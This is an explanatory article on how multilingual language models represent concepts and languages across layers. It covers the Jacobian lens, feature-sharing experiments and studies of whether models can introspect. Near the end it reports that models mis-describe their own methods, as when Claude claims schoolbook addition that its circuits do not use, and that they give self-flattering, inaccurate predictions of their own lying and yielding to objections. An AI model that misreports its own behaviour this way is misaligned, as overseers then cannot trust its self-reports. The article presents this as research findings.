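| Wording only (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Language, alphabet and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |

Changing the language changed the active features more than rewording did, even between two closely related languages. If a Serbian sentence and its Russian version activate similar numbers of features, an overlap of 0.50 means that they share about two thirds of those features. That is a lot of sharing, but far from a complete shared core with only a few language-specific features added. These figures come from only the last token of each sentence and from a much smaller dictionary than Claude's, so they don't show how high the overlap is in Claude.

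Features shared across languages do not always represent concepts. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that were most consistently active in at least four of six languages just before a model answered a reasoning problem. These features marked structure. Some responded to the full stop or colon before the answer, others to the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es"), and others to the start of a new step. Such features are useful for answering in any language, but they provide little evidence about whether a model represents *flower* or *small* without using a language. The swaps in Claude are better evidence because they changed the content of the answer.

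### English as the default output

Anthropic's summary describes a concept of largeness that Claude translates into the language of the question. It leaves out an important finding from the research paper by Lindsey and colleagues, that English has a privileged place in the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as having a multilingual representation with English as the default output, and they give two signs of this. First, the multilingual features that favour saying "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. To produce the French or Chinese word, Claude relies more on additional features specific to that word and language. Second, the features for an opening quotation mark in English barely promote "large" directly. Instead, they suppress other features that would hold back "large" in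 English and favour its equivalents in other languages.

This could explain why the logit lens finds English words in models that work with shared concepts. The lens skips the later layers, where the features for "say this in French" mostly act. If the concept of largeness is already connected to the English word, an early readout would give "large". The state would still be the same for French and English prompts, and no translation would have taken place. Nobody has shown this directly in Claude, but it fits the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama 2.

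*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) gives evidence that English has a special role in three other models, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. To find out what the copied state supplied, they compared the state from the same sentence, the state from a different sentence, the average over all successful prompts, and the average difference between successful and failing prompts.

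In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, copying had almost no effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16, all four versions switched the output to English to about the same extent, so the state there carried an instruction about language but nothing about the particular sentence. From layer 17 onwards, the state from the same sentence worked better than the others, which means that it now also carried the sentence's content. When the successful prompt was for a language other than English, the switch usually came only at layers 22 to 24 and worked in at most 44 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 94 per cent for English. In the other two models, English also came first, then content, then the other target languages.

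Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default. But the signal came from states on prompts that asked for an English translation, so it may simply reflect that request. The experiment does show that the models settle on English earlier and more firmly than on other languages, as one would expect if other languages need extra steps.

### Models trained without English

English could be responsible for the shared space as well as for the default. If a model learns from text that is 90 per cent English, it might connect French and Chinese only by linking each of them to English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages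 shared the rest equally. They also trained one model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. The models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and a second set had 4 layers.

They trained cross-layer transcoders on text balanced between the languages and gave each feature a multilingual score. The score is the entropy H that Wang and colleagues used for language mixing, except that p(l) is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language l. It is scaled so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all of them scores 1.

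In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. This held for every mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, showed the same pattern. The 4-layer models did not, so a network may need a certain depth to develop it.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they varied the training data but hardly varied the architecture. They do show that models develop shared features in their middle layers without English and without any dominant language. This rules out a strong version of the pivot idea, in which languages can connect inside a model only through English. The score has the same weakness as other measures of overlap, since a feature for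 commas would also score highly.

As the share of English in the training text rose, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages grew from 77 to 84 per cent. More English text thus seems to make the shared space more like English, but English does not seem necessary for that space to exist.

The attribution graphs from these models also resemble Claude's. Middle layers had groups of multilingual features for content words, whereas articles and similar words relied mostly on features for one language, as Schut and colleagues had found in Llama 3.1. In the last layers, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in their language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those of another, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but making it the top choice usually took further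 adjustments. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, which again suggests that a model needs less machinery to write in its main language.

### One concept averaged over several languages

*Separating Tongue from Thought* reached a similar result without using features. It copied hidden states from one prompt into another and showed that the output language enters the hidden state before the concept does. In the 32-layer version of Llama 2, for example, one prompt asked for "lemon" in Chinese and another asked for "book" in Italian. Copying a state from the second prompt into the first at layers 12 to 16 changed the answer to the Italian word for "lemon". The answer became the Italian word for "book" only when the state was copied at later layers.

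Two explanations fit this result. The model may represent the concept and the language separately, and combine them at the end. Or it may store something like "book, as a German word", and have learned a separate way of getting from each input language to each output language. To decide between them, *Separating Tongue from Thought* uses an average. Suppose that the state for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

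z(book, German) = z(book) + z(German)

If a model represents concept and language separately, averaging its states for "book" from several languages would leave the concept part, z(book), unchanged and blur only the language part. If the two were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that the model could not use.

One study gave Llama 2 the word for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each in a prompt that asked for a translation into a different language. It averaged the model's internal states at the end of the five words, then used the average to replace the state at the French word in a French-to-Chinese prompt, which named a different concept. Llama 2 then wrote the Chinese word for the concept from the five prompts, with a higher probability than when the replacement state came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same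 pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The same improvement appeared in several other models, including Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23.

They also inserted such an average into a prompt for dictionary definitions, and Llama 2 wrote a definition of the concept. Its definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer.

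The experiment is strong evidence against separate routes for each pair of languages. It tells us less about whether the model works through English, because a model that turned all five words into something near the English "book" could also use their average. One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which may account for part of the improvement. The words were also simple and easy to picture, and the researchers did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. A model that had only concepts common to all languages should have trouble with such words.

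The order in which language and concept appear also varies. In this translation task, the output language came first. The researchers mention parallel work on recalling facts that found the opposite order, and in Qian and Scherrer's study only English came before the content. The finding that concept and language are separate has held up better than any fixed order.

### Can one read the language at every layer?

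Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that it is easy to tell which language a text was in from the state at any of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. One might expect this to be hard in the middle layers if they represent concepts that belong to no language.

Researchers took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over each sentence and then calculated an average point for each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98 or 99 per cent of the sentences were closest to the point for their own language. If the hidden states did not depend on language, each sentence should be about equally far from all three points. The language groups overlapped a little more at layer 8 than at the final layer. Transcripts of TED talks gave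 similar results.

Martins and Dunn also trained a simple classifier to recognise 200 languages from the states at each layer. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. If the middle layers were language-neutral, the score should have dropped sharply there.

The researchers also collected 70 strings from news sources, lightly adapted, that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of each language confirmed this. In most layers, the states for these strings lay between the Portuguese and Spanish groups. The researchers then put a clearly Portuguese or clearly Spanish sentence before each string and measured how far the string's state moved. Portuguese context moved it more than Spanish context did. They conclude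 that the model already treats ambiguous strings as somewhat Spanish.

That last conclusion is shaky. By their count, 77 per cent of the ambiguous strings were closest to the Portuguese point at layer 8. At the last layer, 68 per cent of them were closest to French, a language they can't belong to, as were 97 per cent of the clearly Portuguese strings. At that depth, the distance to an average from parliamentary speeches is probably not a reliable guide to the language of a short news sentence.

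The main finding is solid, but it shows only that language is present in the states, not how large a part of them it is. The same sentences appear in all three languages, so the three averages differ only in what depends on language. Even a small but consistent trace of Portuguese will put a sentence closest to the Portuguese average. Averaging over all the tokens of a sentence strengthens the effect, because the language stays the same from token to token while the concepts change. Martins and Dunn accept that their results don't rule out concepts shared across languages in the middle layers. Their evidence also comes from one small model, and Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in the larger of the two models they studied.

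A model that is going to answer in Portuguese has to represent that language somehow, so we should expect to find information about it at every layer. In Claude's graphs, language features appear alongside the features for smallness and opposites from the first few layers. *Language-independent* can therefore describe part of a hidden state, even if not all of it. A feature is language-independent in this sense if the same content activates it in different languages and changing it has the same effect on the answer in each. Claude's features for "small" and "opposite" roughly meet both conditions for English, French and Chinese.

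The claim "I think in concepts that belong to no particular language" is ambiguous in the same way. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku supports it if it means that the step from "small" to "large" uses mostly the same features in each language. It is false of Llama-3.2-1B, and probably of every capable multilingual model, if it means that the middle layers contain no information about language.

### What the feature method misses

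Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a fraction of the mechanism. The prompts have at most tens of words, and according to Anthropic, understanding the graph for one prompt takes a few hours of human effort. The result about opposites is therefore good evidence that Claude can work this way, but weak evidence about how often it does. The method has not covered long conversations or multi-step arguments in French.

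The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one position to another, although they include the information it moves. This affects a central step in the multilingual example, because the features for "opposite" turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues found this by other means and describe it as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

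Some important signals may not correspond to features. Qian and Scherrer tried to reproduce the early switch to English in Gemma 3 using features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a simpler dictionary trained to rebuild hidden states. Copying whole states put 76 to 97 per cent of the answers into English at the layer where the switch begins. Removing the features associated with the original language, adding those for English, or doing both left the share between 0 and 5 per cent, about the same as with no change. The dictionary rebuilt the states well, so poor reconstruction does not explain the failure. They caution that another dictionary might contain suitable features. Without them, a graph made of features could miss one of the mechanisms that favour English.

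Other errors would make models look less multilingual than they are. A dictionary sometimes splits one concept into several narrow features, for example one for "small" in European languages and another for "small" in Chinese. Two languages could then share a mechanism but appear not to, so Lindsey and colleagues regard their estimates of sharing as a lower bound. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English text represent links between languages weakly or lose them.

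Labels can also make a feature seem to cover more languages than it does. Researchers decide what a feature stands for by looking at examples, and in large collections a language model writes the label. Karne tested features in Gemma 3 that were active for the same content in English and Russian and had labels describing that content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". When the same sentences appeared in Serbian, many of these features were inactive, though their labels gave no sign of this. At layer 53 of 62, they failed to activate for 7 per cent of rephrased English sentences, 15 per cent of the Russian originals and 30 per cent of the Serbian versions. They failed more often for Serbian in Cyrillic letters than in Latin ones (35 against 26 per cent), although the two differ only in spelling.

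Karne suggests that the features work best in the forms of a language that are most common in a model's training. A more general feature may take over where a specific one doesn't activate, so a missing activation doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept. But Lindsey and colleagues call features multilingual based mostly on English, French and Chinese, which are all common in training text, and a feature shared by those three may still be missing when Claude processes Serbian or Swahili.

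## Hidden English words that change a Chinese answer

Karne's Serbian sentences showed how misleading feature labels can be. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no such labels because each direction it uses corresponds to one entry in the model's vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it to run a test that the Llama studies lacked. They replaced a hidden English word while Claude was answering in Chinese and checked whether the answer changed to match. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

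### What the Jacobian lens reads

Where the logit lens ignores the remaining layers, the *Jacobian lens* uses an estimate of what they usually do. Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in h(i, j), the hidden state at position i after layer j. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final state at position i shifts too. So do the final states at later positions i′, through attention. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of a middle-state number and a final-state number. The entries differ from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

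Jⱼ = average of ∂h(i′, m) ÷ ∂h(i, j) over many texts, positions i and positions i′ ≥ i

lens(i, j) = U · norm( Jⱼ h(i, j) )

Here m is the last layer, and U, norm and the final softmax are the same as in the logit lens. The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each to get one matrix per layer that they could use on any prompt.

With the identity matrix in place of Jⱼ, the second formula becomes the logit lens. The final state at position i is h(i, j) plus the later additions fⱼ₊₁ to fₘ, so its derivative is

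I + ∂( fⱼ₊₁ + … + fₘ ) ÷ ∂h(i, j)

The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix I. The Jacobian lens also keeps the second term, averaged over many texts, and the effects on later positions. The two lenses agree in the last few layers, because few additions remain, but they differ in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, compares them on the 34-layer version of Gemma 3 with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21. Both lenses return mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

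Each row of U · Jⱼ is a direction in the hidden states, called the lens vector of one token. A token scores highly if the hidden state points along its lens vector. The lens therefore returns words that the state makes the model more likely to say at some point in an average text, not necessarily next. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word.

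The lens vectors make up the J-space. Typically about 25 of them are active at one position and layer, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the hidden states. Most of the remaining variance seems to relate to things like syntax and bookkeeping. For example, one feature outside the J-space marks the first digit of a page range in a citation.

The J-space still has a large influence on some answers. Gurnee and colleagues took 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step and built a vector for that step without using the lens. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per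 cent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

### From 大 to 长

In one prompt, they ask Claude in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), much like the question Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens lists the English tokens "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer.

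To test whether Claude uses the English words, the researchers exchanged them for others. Take two tokens with lens vectors v₁ and v₂, and let V be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The first step is to measure how much of each vector the state h contains:

c = V⁺ h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the two amounts that together best reproduce h. The next step is to exchange the two amounts, which turns c into c′, and to write the result back:

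h ← h + V( c′ − c )

Swapping "big" and "long" in a state that contains 3 units of "big" and 0.2 of "long" leaves it with 0.2 of "big" and 3 of "long". Everything in the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" at every position and let Claude finish. The answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

They think this suggests that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English' in its intermediate layers" and separately represents which language to translate its output into.

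The first half of that sentence is well supported on this prompt, if "English" means the directions that the lens labels with English words. Later layers use what those directions carry. The "long" vector also can't just push Claude to write the English word, because then Claude would have written "long". The later layers took the content from that vector and the language from somewhere else. The word "Chinese" in the readout is an obvious candidate. Swapping it for "French" would test this, but the paper describes no such swap on this prompt.

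It is less clear whether the directions are English in any stronger sense. The lens identifies the "long" vector by its effect on the English word, but the same direction may also make 长 or the Spanish "largo" more likely. In that case, the researchers swapped one concept shared across languages for another, and the English labels came from the lens.

Some evidence for this reading comes from the same paper. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to individual features from a transcoder, looking separately at what activates a feature and what it then adds to the state. They describe three features that help produce French words:

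| What activates the feature, according to the lens | Other words in the same readout | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "water", "água", "eau", "вод", "aigua" | "avec", "école", "une", "dans" | "eau" and fragments beginning "ea" |
| "love", "amor", "ljub", "romance", "marriage" | "qui", "dans", "avec", "à" | "am" in several scripts, the start of "amour" |
| "game", "play", "иг", "ját", "spiel" | Common French words | "j" in several scripts, the start of "jeu" |

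Each feature responds to a concept together with signs of French, then starts the French word. The input side reads "water" in several languages, whereas one might expect only the English word if Claude first settled on it and then translated it. These are three chosen examples, and the overlap could come partly from the lens vectors of translated words resembling one another. That resemblance is also the reason to doubt that the "long" vector is specific to English.

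Repeating the antonym swap with the vectors for the Chinese or Spanish words would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't describe doing this. If those vectors changed the answer as easily as the English ones, the directions would be shared across languages, whereas the translation claim would be much stronger if only the English vectors worked.

The antonym swap is also a single example, chosen to illustrate the method, and swaps often fail. On 50 factual questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping that step changed the answer as intended in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Another test checked whether a single swap worked across several kinds of question. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials when the concept was a country, but in none of 48 when it was a number word, unless the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

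### Knowing that a passage is Spanish

Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment on language identity, which is easy to mistake for evidence about which language Claude thinks in. They gave Claude a short passage that was plainly in one language but never named it, then a task that depended on the language. At the question's tokens, they swapped the lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. The results below are for a Spanish passage and a swap from "Spanish" to "French".

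| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |
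| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

They repeated this with eight passages. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task. When Claude had to name the language or reason from it, its answer fit the swapped-in language on essentially every trial. The swap largely did not affect how Claude continued the passage or detected the inserted sentence.

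The swap left the passage itself unchanged, so Claude could still use it to continue in Spanish. But Claude had the same passage when it was asked to name the language, and it answered "French". The two kinds of task evidently draw on different information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares continuing the passage to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

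In this experiment, language is a property of the text, like its author or subject. When the J-space contains "Spanish", Claude has registered that the passage is Spanish, but that doesn't mean Claude is thinking in Spanish. Swapping the label to "French" didn't make it think in French either. The label was also an English word, so it is poor evidence for the same-language claim.

Whether such a label appears can depend on the question. The researchers showed Claude a passage in British spelling and asked for either the next word or the author's dialect. Claude continued the passage with "colour", so it was using the dialect. But the dialect's name appeared at several positions in the readouts when the question asked for the dialect, and at few or none when it asked for the next word.

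Removing the contents of the J-space shows the same contrast, though more roughly. At each position, across a band of layers, the researchers deleted the ten strongest lens vectors, except those for words Claude was about to write. Claude still made most of the same next-word predictions on ordinary text, but its translation fell far below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Explicit translation therefore seems to need the J-space, while much routine writing does not.

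This is a problem for the broad claim that Claude writes every Spanish sentence by translating English words in its J-space. If it did, deleting those words should damage ordinary Spanish prose about as much as it damages translation. Gurnee and colleagues don't give the languages of their ordinary text, so their results don't test this directly. The results fit better with the idea that English-labelled words help when Claude has to work something out, such as an antonym, and matter less when it continues a text.

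### Could the lens itself supply the English?

Each lens vector belongs to one vocabulary entry, so the lens can show a word of several tokens only in fragments, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis" and "black" for "blackmail". This probably favours English. In Llama 2's vocabulary, few of the Russian words that Wendler and colleagues tested had their own token, and hardly any of the Estonian ones did. If Claude's vocabulary is similar, a state equally close to an English word and an Estonian one will show up as the English word, because the lens has no vector for the Estonian one. This objection applies less to the antonym example, because 大 appeared in the readout beside "big".

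Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear. They averaged the hidden states at those end points, subtracted the average for all words and corrected for the directions in which states vary most. On questions whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens did worse on longer words, while the template lens did about as well at every length. When they swapped the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", Claude called the composer of *Swan Lake* German. A template lens with matched lists of English, Chinese and Estonian words would be a fairer test of which language a state is closest to, but the paper doesn't describe one.

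The text sample may also bias the lens. Gurnee and colleagues say it resembles pretraining data but don't give its mix of languages. If it is mostly English, as Llama 2's training text was, then Jⱼ describes what a state usually leads to in English text. A state that meant "big" without belonging to any language would mostly lead to the word "big" there, so the lens would rank "big" above 大. The researchers varied the number of texts and tried leaving out some token positions, but they don't describe varying the mix of languages.

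The sample can't be the whole explanation, though. The logit lens uses no sample, and on a multilingual prompt in the same paper it also showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the answer. (The tuned lens went straight to the answer, as Wendler and colleagues had feared it would.) The antonym swap doesn't depend on the sample's languages in the same way, because changing the direction changed the Chinese reply regardless of the direction's label in the lens.

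Researchers could test the sample's influence by fitting one lens on Chinese text and another on English text, then checking whether "big" still comes up in both. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) provides suitable material. It computed Jacobians for four open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on 96 texts, including program code, dialogues, and Wikipedia articles in English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili. The aim was to describe the shape of the matrices, not the language of the words they return.

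### The lens on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the antonym swap on Claude because it requires access to the model's hidden states. But Anthropic released the code, and Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page lets anyone try the method on models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

Early replications mostly support the method. Anthropic published commentaries on the paper by outside researchers, including Dehaene, Naccache and Neel Nanda, who heads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In his commentary, Nanda independently replicates some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and calls the lens useful but limited. This may be the same replication.

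*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of 300 words, the researchers added the word's lens vector to the hidden states about halfway through the network and scored 1,500 candidate words. In 18 of the models, the chosen word came first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. In Qwen3-8B, it did so in 52 per cent of cases at that depth and 98.7 per cent further on. The formula also predicted fairly well how much every other word would rise or fall, with an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less after shuffling the words. So the vectors generally have the effect their definition implies, but this doesn't show which language a model uses when nobody is steering it.

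*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens results on GPT-2, first with 30 texts and then with 150. The logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested, and the Jacobian lens gave it a single-digit rank only at the last layer. This is partly expected, because Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens poor at anticipating the output. But the post reports that the Jacobian lens did worse even on a task where it should in theory do better. GPT-2 is old and small, and the lens may need a more capable model, which would also limit its use on the smaller models in earlier studies.

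### An English message answered in Russian

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that returns whole paragraphs instead of single words. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state h and writes a description z of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a hidden state R(z). Training tries to make the average of

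‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. A description that leaves out something important makes the state harder to rebuild, so training favours informative ones. After training, the rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the real ones.

Anthropic used this tool on the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. For each one, they counted how often the tool's descriptions mentioned each language. The language of the reply appeared well before the model began writing it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model still answered in Russian when they changed the user's "vodka" to "champagne", so the Russian reply did not depend on the mention of vodka.

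The descriptions focused on the user's first language, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples, which they later found. In these examples, someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on them would learn to answer some English messages in Russian.

The Jacobian lens gave a different result for the same conversation. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator lens readouts from one layer, about 70 per cent of the way through the network, and asked it to check claims from the autoencoder study. It found no tokens specific to Russian before "vodka", so it rejected the claim that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start. The benchmark counted this as an error because it used the autoencoder's findings as the correct answers, so it can't show which tool was right. The champagne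 test and the faulty training data favour the autoencoder's account. But autoencoder descriptions often contain false details. One quoted the line "Here is a verse that's short and sweet" from a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single statements.

Even if the model did represent the user as Russian throughout, it could hold that belief about the user in any form, and the descriptions can't reveal which. The verbalizer began its training by imitating English summaries written by another Claude model, so it will describe a state in English whether the state came from an English email or a Chinese poem. When the researchers translated its descriptions into French, the reconstructor rebuilt the hidden states almost as well as before. The fact that the descriptions are in English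 is therefore not evidence that Claude thinks in English.

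## Can a model tell which language it thinks in?

Anthropic's verbalizer describes Claude's hidden states in English because its training began with English summaries. A chatbot's statement "I think in English" may likewise be a product of its training. The statement could still be true, but its value as evidence depends on what produced it.

A model's answer about which language it thinks in has four likely sources. One is its training text, which includes a good deal of writing about how chatbots handle languages. Another is the assistant character that developers train it to play. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of Claude models by Anthropic, points out that this training lets a model correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model without inspecting its internal states. A model can also infer an answer from the conversation,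 such as "Italian" when the question is in Italian or "English" after a page of its own English reasoning. Finally, it may introspect, which requires that the state it describes helped cause the description.

The Anthropic study sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state has to be accurate, and it has to depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. That dependence has to run inside the model and not through text it has already written, which rules out a model that reads its own English reasoning and concludes that it thinks in English. Finally, the model has to register the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because of the stimulation. The answer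 would be accurate, but the model would not have recognised the state. A test that pushed a model towards the word "Chinese" and then asked which language it thinks in would have the same weakness.

### What people had already written

The translation claim was in print before anyone had measured it. The Estonian article about a machine that "thinks in English" dates from 2023, and Wendler and colleagues published their measurements a year later. RaRa Digilab's May 2023 article *Estonian culture can thrive in the age of artificial intelligence* cites experts at the Institute of the Estonian Language who considered ChatGPT's knowledge of Estonian a coincidental by-product. Readers who agreed could easily suppose that the model did its internal processing in English.

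Popular accounts of the later research lost some of its detail. ChatGPT-4's summary of the paper by Wendler and colleagues had already turned it into the translation claim. *In che lingua “pensa” l’intelligenza artificiale?* (2025), an article on the Italian popular-science site Geopop, then drew on Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku to say that AI "thinks" in neither English nor Italian but builds an abstract representation of concepts. The article generalizes from one model to all AI and leaves out the special role of English.

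By mid-2025, a model's training data could have included both the translation claim and the shared-concept claim, each presented as a research finding. If models' answers come from training text, a model whose data end in 2023 should tend to give the translation claim and one from 2026 the shared-concept claim, even if the two work the same way internally. Anyone with access to both models could easily test this, but the result would only be suggestive, because outsiders don't know how much of this writing each model was trained on or whether its developers added examples on the subject.

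### A sum and its schoolbook explanation

Anthropic's researchers have compared a model's account of its own method with the method they traced. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path used only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

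They then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it isn't the one in the graph. The researchers also traced the answer within this longer conversation to check that the method had not changed, and found the same features.

The researchers had also tested part of this graph on a citation. The feature for a 6 and a 9 helped Claude predict the year 1995, because the volume number ended in 6 and the journal's founding implied a year ending in 9. When they replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

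Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, while training shaped its circuits for addition by whatever reduced its errors, and nothing made the two agree. The language question looks similar. A model can repeat the standard account of how chatbots handle French, or of how people add, without examining its own processing. The addition evidence comes from one sum on one model from 2024, so it shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong but not how often that happens.

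### Reports on grammar, behaviour and languages

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tests a simpler kind of self-knowledge, namely whether models can report their own probabilities. Take two sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differ in one word, only one of them grammatical. A model's preference is the difference between their log probabilities:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

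The researchers also asked each model about the sentences, in eight wordings such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and used the probabilities of its possible answers to calculate how strongly it chose S₁. They call this second preference ΔMeta. If model A can consult its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a nearly identical model B. Some of the models differ only in the random numbers from which training started, so B could be very close to A.

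The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and analysed the 294 sentence pairs on which at least a twentieth of the models disagreed. Models did well whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, but the two methods often favoured different sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and the match was not detectably better when both came from the same model. The researchers reached the same conclusion in a second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text.

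When models with at least 70 billion parameters were asked about grammar, their answers were more accurate than judgments based on their own probabilities. They may be answering partly from what they have read about English grammar, just as a model might say which language it thinks in by repeating news coverage. The models had no training in self-report, and the experiment concerned what they would write, not how they arrive at it. Still, a model's probabilities are much closer to its output than the language of its middle layers is, so the failure is a bad sign for reports about that language.

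*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes a similar comparison for behaviour. It uses nine evaluations of, for example, how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, or lies under pressure. The researchers asked models how often they would do such things in various situations, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour. The twelve entries came from six laboratories and included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each with and without reasoning.

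| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
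| Other models' measured behaviour, without asking anyone | 0.53 |

Models' predictions were no less accurate when the question didn't refer to the models themselves. The strongest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at telling which tendencies were their own. The word "you" did consistently lower the rates that models gave for harmful behaviours, by an average of 15 percentage points compared with the rates they gave for an AI agent in general. That looks like the influence of the assistant character, and it is a reason to distrust any answer that a developer might like a model to give.

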